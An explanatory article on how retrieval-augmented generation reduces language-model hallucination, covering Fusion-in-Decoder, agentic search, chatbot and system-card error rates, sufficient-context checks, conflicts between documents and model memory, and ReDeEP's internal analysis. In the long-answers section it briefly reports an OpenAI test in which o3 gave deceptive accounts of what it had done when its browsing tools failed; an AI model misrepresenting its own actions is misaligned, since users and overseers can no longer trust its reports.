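BART and similar models have an encoder that turns the input into vectors and a decoder that writes the output from them. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) uses this division in a method called *Fusion-in-Decoder*. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question. The decoder then receives the vectors for all passages at once and can draw on any of them when writing each token.

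The method doesn't weight documents or average separate predictions. When the decoder reaches the year in the Hemingway example, it has both passages and the title it has written, so it can learn to take the year from the passage that mentions that title, though nothing forces it to. In the chatbot experiment, a version of Fusion-in-Decoder with five documents hallucinated in 7.9% of responses, about as often as RAG-Sequence.

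Encoding passages separately also saves computation. An encoder compares every token in its input with every other token. For 100 passages of 250 tokens, reading them as one text takes 25,000² = 625 million comparisons, while reading them separately takes 100 × 250² = 6.25 million. The computation needed for encoding therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages rather than to its square. Izacard and Grave found that accuracy kept improving as the number of passages increased to 100.

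The drawback is that the retriever doesn't learn from the generator's errors. The formula leaves out the document weights, so training on the answers can't adjust them.

### What current systems do

Most systems in 2025 and 2026 use a simpler method. Software puts the best passages into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them, and an ordinary language model continues the text:

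p(y|x) = Π p(yᵢ|x, z₁…zₖ, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The model has all k passages in its context when it generates each token, as in Fusion-in-Decoder, but it needs no special architecture or joint training with the retriever. A developer can therefore combine any search engine with any model.

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, that this one-shot design is weak because it searches before the model has done any reasoning. Suppose a user asks how old the author of *The Shining* was when the book came out. A search for the whole question may return pages about the novel but nothing about Stephen King's birth. The system then needs to search for King's date of birth, and that query depends on the result of the first search.

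In *agentic search*, the model can make that second query itself, because it can call the retriever as a tool while working on the answer. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes some reasoning, and then either a search query or a final answer, each between special markers. If it writes a query, the system runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then continues from that context, and the loop repeats until it writes an answer or reaches a step limit.

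A developer can set up this loop with instructions alone or by training a model. *Search-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach two models when to search and what to search for. Commercial models offer the same function. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude determines from the prompt when to search, the company's servers run the search, and the process can repeat several times before the final answer.

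More searches give the system more chances to find a missing fact, but also to make a mistake. For example, if the model is looking for an author's birthday and misidentifies the author in the first step, it will search for the wrong person's birthday in the second, and may find a reliable page about that person.

### Fine-tuning and long documents

Retrieval is one of several ways to give a model new facts. Another is *fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on text containing the facts and changes its weights. The facts then become parametric knowledge, and the developer must train the model again when the facts change. With retrieval, the developer only needs to update the collection and its index.

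Lewis and colleagues tested how changing the retrieval index affects a model's answers. They asked the same generator who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using an index built from Wikipedia as it stood at either the start or the end of that period.

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
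| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the index was enough to update most of the answers, although about 30% were wrong even with the matching index. The experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on the new leaders, so it can't show whether replacing the index or fine-tuning is more accurate. The two methods can also be combined. Lewis and colleagues had already fine-tuned their generator, though to answer questions from documents and not to memorise new facts.

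A user can also paste a whole long document into the prompt. This needs no retriever, so no search can miss the relevant passage, and the model receives each statement with its surrounding text. The FACTS Grounding test works this way. But the user must already know which document contains the answer, and the document must fit into the model's context. The Wikipedia collection of Lewis and colleagues, at about 2.1 billion words, is far too large. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often overlook relevant information in the middle of a long input. A developer can combine the two approaches by using a retriever to choose a document and then supplying all of it.

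### The argument for retrieval

The case for retrieval as a remedy for hallucination rests on four premises:

1. The fact is in the collection.
2. The retriever finds it.
3. The generator uses it.
4. The generator adds nothing else.

If all four hold, the answer is true and the retrieved text supports it. Nothing in the design guarantees any of them.

The first premise depends on what the developer put into the collection. The pipeline doesn't check the documents against the world, so it indexes a misprinted date like any other. The collection can also be out of date, as it was for most of the 2018 leaders when Lewis and colleagues used the 2016 index.

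Retrieval can fail even if the collection is perfect, because the dot product measures similarity, not whether a passage contains the answer. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, however poor they are. In tests by Karpukhin and colleagues, the top 20 passages didn't contain the answer for about 22% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, and the top 100 still missed it for about 15%. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty document that the system could favour when it retrieved nothing useful, but left it out because it didn't improve performance.

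A retrieved document in the context only changes the probabilities of the next token, and the generator may give it little weight. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, Lewis and colleagues saw the retriever collapse, returning the same documents whatever the input. The generator learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART without retrieval.

The fourth premise fails most easily, since the generator keeps the knowledge stored in its weights and can still produce any token in its vocabulary. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset for which no retrieved document contained the right answer. Some of those documents may have held useful clues, but the generator could also draw on its weights. Relying on memorized knowledge helps when the remembered fact is right, but it can also add a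 false date to an otherwise well-supported answer.

The risks accumulate because all four premises must hold together. If each held in 90% of the cases where the previous ones did, all four would hold in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. The share of correct answers could still be higher, since a model sometimes knows a fact that the retriever missed. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a system is answering from its documents, so researchers have to compare the answer with what the retriever returned.

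## How much retrieval reduces hallucination

Retrieval can reduce hallucination greatly or hardly at all, depending mainly on how often the model would be wrong without it. In a 2021 experiment, retrieval cut the share of a chatbot's responses containing a hallucination from 68% to 8%. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, web search cut one model's wrong answers to short factual questions from about half to under 5%. Another model's false claims about general concepts fell only from 1.1% to 0.7%.

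### A chatbot with and without Wikipedia

In 2021, Shuster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research compared ways of combining retrieved passages. They also tested the same language model without retrieval, so their results measure what retrieval itself contributes.

The main dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia, contains 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) on topics ranging from e-books to toga parties. One person in each pair, the "wizard", could read Wikipedia passages while replying, and the dataset records which text each reply drew on. The models had to write the wizard's next reply.

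The baseline was BART-Large, a 400-million-weight model that the researchers trained on these conversations without documents. The other systems added a retriever that searched all of Wikipedia. One of them, FiD-RAG, first trained its retriever with the RAG formula and then used it with Fusion-in-Decoder.

In a conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART-Large wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token gave the right year, 1977, and described him as a French coach and former player. FiD-RAG also gave 1977 but called him the current manager of Monaco. That claim matched the researchers' copy of Wikipedia, which dated from his time in the job, but was wrong by the time they wrote the paper.

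Researchers from the same laboratory then rated 100 responses from each system, all on topics absent from the training conversations. They counted a response as hallucinated if any part of it was factually incorrect or mixed up ideas.

| System | Documents | Some hallucination | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | none | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
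| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Retrieval reduced hallucinations without limiting the chatbots to small talk, which would also have avoided errors. With FiD-RAG and five documents, the share of responses with some correct knowledge nearly tripled while hallucinations fell.

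Shuster and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction of "over 60%", which is the difference in percentage points (68.2 − 7.9 = 60.3). The relative reduction is larger, as FiD-RAG lowered the share of responses with a hallucination by 60.3 / 68.2, or about 88%.

RAG-Sequence's responses engaged the raters 71.2% of the time, compared with 85.5% for BART-Large, so the researchers' conclusion that factuality does not seem to reduce conversational ability is too favorable to RAG-Sequence. They attribute such drops to responses that stay too close to the retrieved text.

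### How much 100 responses can show

With 100 responses per system, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 77% for BART-Large and from 4% to 15% for FiD-RAG with five documents. These ranges are far apart, so chance can't explain the main result.

The effect of going from five to 25 documents is less certain. FiD-RAG's hallucinations rose by 11.9 points, with a margin of error of about 9.4 points. RAG-Token's rose by only 4.5 points, which could easily be chance. RAG-Sequence's engagingness fell by 14.3 points, with a margin of about 11, so that drop is probably real. FiD-RAG's engagingness fell by 7.5 points, which may be chance.

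These margins are approximate because some percentages may be based on fewer than 100 responses. Raters could mark a response as "unclear", and a figure such as 68.2% can't come from exactly 100 ratings.

The raters may also have known which responses came from BART-Large. Alongside each response, they saw the retrieved document that shared the most words with it, and BART-Large had no such document. Raters who hoped that retrieval would work might have been stricter with the baseline, but this is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap, because they could also check responses against the Wikipedia text behind the human reply.

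### Knowledge F1

Human ratings are slow, so Shuster and colleagues also needed an automatic score. A common one is F1, which measures how many words a response shares with a reference text:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the reference)

For chatbots, the reference is usually the human reply, so a model can score well by imitating how people chat, without stating any facts. The researchers therefore introduced *Knowledge F1*, which uses the same formula but compares the response with the text that the wizard drew on.

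Suppose the wizard read "The Shining is a 1977 horror novel" and replied "I love it! It scared me in 1977". With every word counted, three possible model responses score as follows.

| Response | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| I love it! It is great | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| I love it! It is a 1977 horror novel | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| I love it! It is a 1979 horror novel | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Ordinary F1 is nearly the same for the first and second responses, while Knowledge F1 is clearly higher for the one with the facts. But the third response has the wrong year and still gets a Knowledge F1 of 0.50, because the score only counts matching words. A true fact that the wizard did not use also adds little to the score. Knowledge F1 therefore measures whether the model uses relevant knowledge, but showing whether it hallucinates also requires human ratings.

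On topics that also appeared in the training data, RAG-Token with five documents raised BART-Large's ordinary F1 only from 21.0 to 22.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but raised its Knowledge F1 from 17.7 to 26.0. Given the wizard's own text instead of search results, BART-Large reached a Knowledge F1 of 61.2, compared with 35.9 for the wizards' own replies. Retriever failures don't explain the whole gap between 26.0 and 61.2, since another passage may support an equally good reply.

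Knowledge F1 depends on the task. On a second dataset, of conversations about films, retrieval raised the score from 6.6 to 8.2, and supplying the right paragraph raised it only to 8.6. The human replies scored 5.2, so people rarely repeated the paragraph's wording and the score had little room to rise.

Knowledge F1 does agree with the human ratings on the effect of retrieving more documents. FiD-RAG's score on familiar topics fell from 27.7 with five documents to 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100, which is lower than BART-Large's score without retrieval. Izacard and Grave, however, had found that accuracy on factual questions kept improving up to 100 passages. A conversation is a vaguer search query than a factual question, so the extra passages are probably off topic more often.

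### Short questions with search on and off

BART-Large is tiny by current standards, and newer models store far more facts. The clearest published figures for a newer model with and without search are for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. These figures come from system cards, documents in which a developer describes its tests of a model.

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives results without browsing, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gives results with browsing. Both cover SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

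| Test | Browsing | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | off | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | on | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% |
| PersonQA | off | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | on | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1% |

Browsing removed more than 90% of the wrong answers on both tests, a relative reduction at least as large as in the chatbot experiment. With browsing, o3 also left fewer questions unanswered, so the reduction did not come from greater caution.

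The two error rates being compared come from separate documents, so something besides browsing may have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives o3 an error rate of 46% on SimpleQA without the web, not 51%. With over 4,000 questions, chance alone is unlikely to produce a 5-point gap. According to the card, its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. If 46% is the right baseline, browsing still removed 90% of the errors.

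SimpleQA also suits web search unusually well. Its questions are hard to answer from memory, but each has a short, fixed answer that is often on a web page. A model with a browser might even find a published copy of the test's answers, a problem known as contamination. In the card with the browsing results, OpenAI raises this problem for other tests.

At this level, some of the remaining "errors" probably come from flawed grading. ChatGPT agent, a newer system that browses more thoroughly, answered 91.4% of questions correctly, fewer than o3. OpenAI staff examined the cases and found that the agent had sometimes uncovered flaws in the grading, for example where Wikipedia may be inaccurate. A difference of a few points near the top of SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence of which system is more truthful.

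### Long answers with search on and off

The GPT-5 card has a better-matched comparison for long answers. OpenAI took prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, then used a browser to mark each claim as true, false or unsure. The error rates are shares of claims, not of answers.

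The figures below come from two charts in the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Prompts | Browsing off | Browsing on | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | −36% |
| GPT-5 thinking | objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | −43% |
| GPT-5 thinking | biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | −73% |
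| o3 | concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | −24% |
| o3 | objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | −35% |
| o3 | biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | −76% |
| o4-mini | concepts | 2.3% | 3.1% | +35% |
| o4-mini | objects | 9.6% | 4.1% | −57% |
| o4-mini | biographies | 37.7% | 5.1% | −86% |

Browsing helped every model most with biographies, which are full of dates, places and job titles that follow no pattern. It helped least with broad concepts, which many texts in the training data explain. For o4-mini, a smaller model, the error rate on concepts was 0.8 points higher with browsing, though this may be noise.

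The judge checks claims on the web, which is also where a browsing model finds them. If a widely copied web page is wrong, the model may repeat the mistake and the judge may then confirm it. The right-hand columns don't count these errors, so the true benefit of browsing could be somewhat smaller than they show.

Real use is harder than these prompts. OpenAI also tested models with browsing on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, and found that 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were wrong (chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*). At least one major false claim appeared in 22% of o3's responses. There is no matching result with browsing off, so these figures don't show how much search reduced errors. The judge for this test was also imperfect. Human reviewers agreed with it on only 75% of the claims, though OpenAI inspected the disagreements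 and concluded that the judge tended to be right more often than the reviewers.

A user who relies on search is worse off when it breaks down than one who knows that search is off and the model is answering from memory. In another test in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI disabled the browsing tools or made them return errors during tasks that required them. It classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or knew, compared with 11% for GPT-5 thinking.

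### Newer models and independent tests

All the figures for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 above come from OpenAI, which sells these models. Outside checks are narrower. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, an excerpt from a *Nature* article, reports a test by Akari Asai in which GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, half as many as the older GPT-4o. On HalluHard, the test of longer conversations, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, a much weaker effect than on SimpleQA.

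Developers' more recent reports are less useful for measuring how much retrieval helps. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not compare results with search on and off.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, its frontier model of spring 2026, on three factual benchmarks without web search, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. On the company's own set of hard questions, the model got 60.1% right, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the other 27% wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41% right. As models answer more questions correctly from memory, the same retriever has fewer errors to correct, so the 2025 results for o3 may overstate how much search helps a model of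 late 2026.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has many studies of retrieval, but they are hard to combine. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* pooled 15 studies in which models had to name a patient's disease. Augmented systems ranked the correct disease first in 52.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 42.0% to 62.9%), compared with 35.4% (30.6% to 40.4%) for models without augmentation.

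This 17-point gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone, because the "augmented" group mixes retrieval with fine-tuning and with agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own. The two groups also come largely from different studies, with different models and patients, so easier cases may explain part of the gap. A wrong diagnosis is also not always a hallucination in the sense of an invented fact, because the model may have accurate information about the disease and still draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

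The results also varied widely. I², the estimated share of variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 99.6%. On one benchmark, RareBench, accuracy ranged from 14.6% to 65.8%. A hospital therefore can't assume it would gain the 17 points that separate the two averages.

### Why the effect varies

A rough formula shows why the same remedy can remove nine errors in ten on one test and almost none on another. Let m be the model's error rate without documents and c the share of questions for which the retriever supplies the answer. Let e be the error rate on those questions, since the model can still misread a good document. If the model does no better or worse than before on the remaining questions, then

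error rate with retrieval = c × e + (1 − c) × m

The table uses made-up values, with e fixed at 2%.

| Error rate from memory (m) | With 90% coverage | With 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 21.2% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

Retrieval helps most when the model's memory is poor and the collection covers nearly every question, as with o3 on SimpleQA. When the model is right 99% of the time without retrieval, adding it makes answers slightly less accurate, because the model is more likely to misread a document than to misremember the fact. Real systems will often do worse than the formula suggests, because facts missing from a collection tend to be obscure ones that the model doesn't remember either.

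A fact's rarity affects the result mainly through m. In the medical review, the accuracy of models working alone fell by 5.8 points for each 10% increase in a benchmark's share of ultra-rare diseases. The reviewers chose this analysis after seeing the data and label it exploratory.

Shuster and colleagues likewise report a larger percentage improvement on unfamiliar topics. FiD-RAG raised Knowledge F1 over BART-Large by 70% (12.2 points) on topics from the training conversations and by 85% (12.8 points) on new ones. The percentages differ mostly because BART-Large scored lower on the new topics.

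Better memory can reduce errors more than search does. In OpenAI's long-answer tests, GPT-5 thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three sets of prompts. The gap was smallest for biographies, where memory is least reliable, with error rates of 3.7% for GPT-5 thinking and 5.7% for o3.

Retrieval also depends on what the collection covers, as Lewis and colleagues' test with an out-of-date index showed, and on how easy the collection is to search. Shuster and colleagues replaced the whole of Wikipedia with the opening paragraphs of about 3,000 articles on the topics in their dataset. On unfamiliar topics, RAG-Token's Knowledge F1 rose from 22.7 to 26.3. The smaller collection added no facts, but it gave the retriever fewer wrong passages to choose from. A company that knows what its users will ask about may therefore gain more from a small, well-chosen collection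 than from searching everything.

A larger generator does not always make better use of what the retriever finds. Shuster and colleagues paired the same retriever with three sizes of BlenderBot, a family of chatbot models. Knowledge F1 on familiar topics fell from 23.9 for the smallest model to 20.2 for the largest, which had over thirty times as many weights. They suggest that the largest model relied on its conversational fluency instead of the retrieved knowledge.

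## When the retrieved evidence is missing, wrong or ignored

A retriever can return passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, or passages that give a wrong answer. Even when the right answer is in its context, a generator may write something else. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a strict instruction to follow the documents makes a model less likely to ignore a correct passage but more likely to repeat a false one.

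### Relevant text without the answer

Suppose a user asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's "page not found" error its number. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives two passages for this question. One places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The other explains that a 404 error means the server can't find a page, perhaps because of a mistyped address. The second passage doesn't name a laboratory, but it is highly relevant, and a retriever that scores similarity could easily rank it first.

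*Sufficient context* is retrieved text that contains enough to answer the question definitively. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true. The passage that tells the CERN story is sufficient even though the story is probably a legend.

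Retrieved text is insufficient if it is incomplete or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

Because the definition doesn't refer to the right answer, a system can check whether the context is sufficient before it replies. To find out how well a model can do this, Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time (with a margin of error of about 5 points). Searching the context for the reference answer gave 81% agreement, but a live system can't use this method because it has no reference answer.

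The researchers then used Gemini to label three standard datasets. FreshQA asks about facts that change, and people had chosen its source pages. About 77% of its questions had sufficient context, compared with about 45% for Musique, whose questions each combine two to four simpler ones, and 44% for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. The researchers didn't try to optimise retrieval, so a better retriever might raise the HotpotQA figure. Musique's passages, however, come with the dataset, which its makers describe as answerable.

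### Guessing from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues also gave the 115 human-labelled examples to several models. The context was sufficient in 63 of them and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
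| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but still answered 15% to 40% of them wrongly. On the larger datasets, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several linked facts.

Retrieval also made the models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this drop is desirable, since documents are supposed to make questions answerable. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any context, even if it lacks the answer, makes a model more confident.

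Rashtchian and Juan, two of the co-authors, report in their summary that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The comparison probably overstates the harm, because the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the documents lacked sufficient information. Those questions are likely to be harder.

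Insufficient context can also help. GPT-4o answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly when the context was insufficient, not far below its 71.9% with sufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time. In others, the documents supplied one fact needed for the answer and the model remembered the other. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers.

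### Splitting the error rate

Retrieving documents that lack the answer can change a model's error rate, an effect the earlier formula for the error rate with retrieval left out. If s is the share of questions with sufficient context, e₁ the error rate on those questions and e₂ the error rate on the rest, the overall error rate is s × e₁ + (1 − s) × e₂. The table uses invented numbers to show how the three quantities affect the result.

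| System | s | e₁ | e₂ | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 8% | 50% | 5.6% + 15.0% = 20.6% |
| Better retriever | 85% | 8% | 50% | 6.8% + 7.5% = 14.3% |
| More abstention when evidence is missing | 70% | 8% | 25% | 5.6% + 7.5% = 13.1% |
| More careful reading | 70% | 4% | 50% | 2.8% + 15.0% = 17.8% |

At the starting point, nearly three quarters of the errors come from the 30% of questions with insufficient context, so halving the error rate on the other 70% helps least.

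On the 115 labelled examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 21 wrong answers, 19 of them with insufficient context. GPT-4o gave 16 wrong answers, 8 of them with insufficient context. Perfect retrieval could therefore have prevented most of Claude's errors but only about half of GPT-4o's.

### Abstaining or searching again

Joren and colleagues built a system that can abstain from answering. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or not, and the main model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. A logistic regression combines the two signals to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. The developer sets the predicted risk above which the system abstains.

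Adding the sufficiency label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions it answered by over 5%, compared with using the model's own confidence alone, when the system answered about 70% of all questions. For Gemma, the gain exceeded 10% at the most cautious settings. The label made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where its regression weight was zero.

Training a model to abstain worked much less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. In 400 of these, the context was insufficient, and they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On HotpotQA, abstentions fell from 9.2% of questions before training to 2% after, and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. A version trained without any "I don't know" examples never abstained. The training was unstable, so this is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

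A reranker can move a sufficient passage above one that is merely relevant, but only if the first search found it. Rashtchian and Juan say that Google's reranker improves accuracy, but they give no figures. A later Google experiment suggests that reranking alone leaves many questions unanswered. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the evidence is sufficient and searches again if something is missing. One test question asks which of the two most-watched American television finales ran longer, and by how much. A first search may identify *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* without giving their running times. The check detects that the times are missing, and a second search finds them (150 and about 98 minutes).

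This system was up to 34% more accurate than Google's standard one, which already included a reranker. But this system also plans its searches and rewrites queries, so the gain can't all be attributed to the sufficiency check. Google was also testing its own product.

### Documents that contradict the model's memory

Sufficiency checks can't detect a false document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what models do when a document contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 1,294 questions from pages about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Six models first answered each question without the source page. The researchers then changed the answer in the page and asked again with that page in the context. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and made slight or absurd changes to names, such as changing Bob Green to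 Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o made equally good use of correct documents, but Opus repeated the errors in only about half as many false ones. A model can therefore resist errors in retrieved documents without losing the benefit of retrieval.

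Models followed a document less often when its value was far from the one they gave without it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, but the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that value, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

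Retrieval helps only if the model sometimes uses documents over its memory, but a model that always does so repeats all their errors. The model often has little information for choosing between the two. If it remembers one prime minister and a document names another, the document may be newer or it may be wrong. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents have the least effect on models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is unfortunate for facts that change, because that is where newer documents are most useful.

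Wu and colleagues tried a simple rule for choosing between the model's answer from memory and its answer from the document, which is to keep the one the model gives the higher probability. A refined version compares each probability's rank among answers of the same kind, because the two sets of probabilities have very different distributions. The refined version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, with equal weight given to conflicts where the document was wrong and conflicts where the model's memory was wrong.

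Judging from the published figures, the rule reduced how often GPT-4o followed a false document from about 61% of cases to 21%, but increased how often it stuck to a false memory from about 4% to 17%. By a rough estimate from these figures, the rule improves GPT-4o's accuracy only if the document is wrong in more than about one conflict in four or five. Wu and colleagues deliberately used far more errors than a normal collection would contain, so with well-maintained documents the rule would probably lower accuracy.

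### Conflict tests since ClashEval

Newer models are still vulnerable to plausible errors. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2025) on tasks that a model should answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 normally answered 89.2% correctly, but 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction. The setup differs from ClashEval's, so these figures can't show whether models have improved since 2024.

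Earlier results also disagree widely about how often models trust a document over their memory. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in documents and found that models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages that argued for a false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, experiments that only swap names underestimate the danger of a well-written false page.

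A conflict test also has to establish what each model answers from memory. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) therefore uses only questions that the model under test answers correctly without documents. The older ConflictQA dataset labels as "memory" the answers GPT-4 gave when the dataset was built, and a newer model may answer differently.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should repeat a false answer from a retrieved document. *FIDES* (2026) inserts false answers into documents and counts a model as successful if it repeats them, whereas ClashEval counts the same behaviour as an error. Each rule suits a different use. A company that wants answers from its current travel policy needs the model to follow the document, even if most companies have a different policy, but someone asking about a drug dose needs the true value. A high score for faithfulness under conflict may therefore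 be a warning sign for a system that searches the open web.

### Evidence that the model ignores

A model sometimes contradicts a correct document in its context, for example by writing that *The Shining* came out in 1979 when the document gives 1977. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause of such errors inside the network.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and some of them, called copying heads, mainly carry that information forward unchanged. A *feed-forward network* then processes the result. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of the model's parametric knowledge. Both parts add their output to a running vector, which the model eventually converts into probabilities for the next token. In the example, a copying head might carry 1977 to the position where the model writes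 the year, and a later feed-forward network might then raise the probability of 1979.

The researchers measured the two influences separately. For each attention head, they averaged the vectors of the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention. The *external context score* is the similarity between this average and the vector of the token the model is writing. For the *parametric knowledge score*, they converted the running vector into token probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network, and measured how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

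They applied these scores to Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher context score in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. In later layers, the feed-forward networks changed the probabilities more in hallucinated responses. The heads usually attended to the relevant text, but the model lost the information before it wrote the answer.

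To test whether these parts affect truthfulness, the researchers added noise to the copying heads' attention and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward networks. Each change made truthful responses less probable, and had a larger effect than the same change to other heads or networks. Truthful answers therefore depend on these parts, but the experiment doesn't prove that their failure causes most errors in normal use.

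ReDeEP turns the two measurements into a hallucination score,

H = α × (parametric knowledge scores) − β × (external context scores)

with each group summed over the networks or heads most closely linked to hallucination. On RAGTruth, its AUROC (here the probability that a hallucinated response scores higher than a truthful one) was 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. The best competing detectors reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71. On a second dataset, ReDeEP's lead was larger for the two Llama-2 models but slightly smaller for Llama-3-8B. The RAGTruth gains are modest for such a detailed account of the mechanism.

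Sun and colleagues also built a system that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward networks when the score passes a threshold. This somewhat reduced hallucinations, as judged by GPT-4o. But the study covers only cases where the retrieved text is accurate. If a retrieved document were false, the same intervention could make the model copy the error more reliably.

The account may also not generalise. All three models are small by current standards, and the researchers describe their scores as proxies. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues (2025) that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Strengthening a fixed list of heads might therefore fail on a new kind of question.

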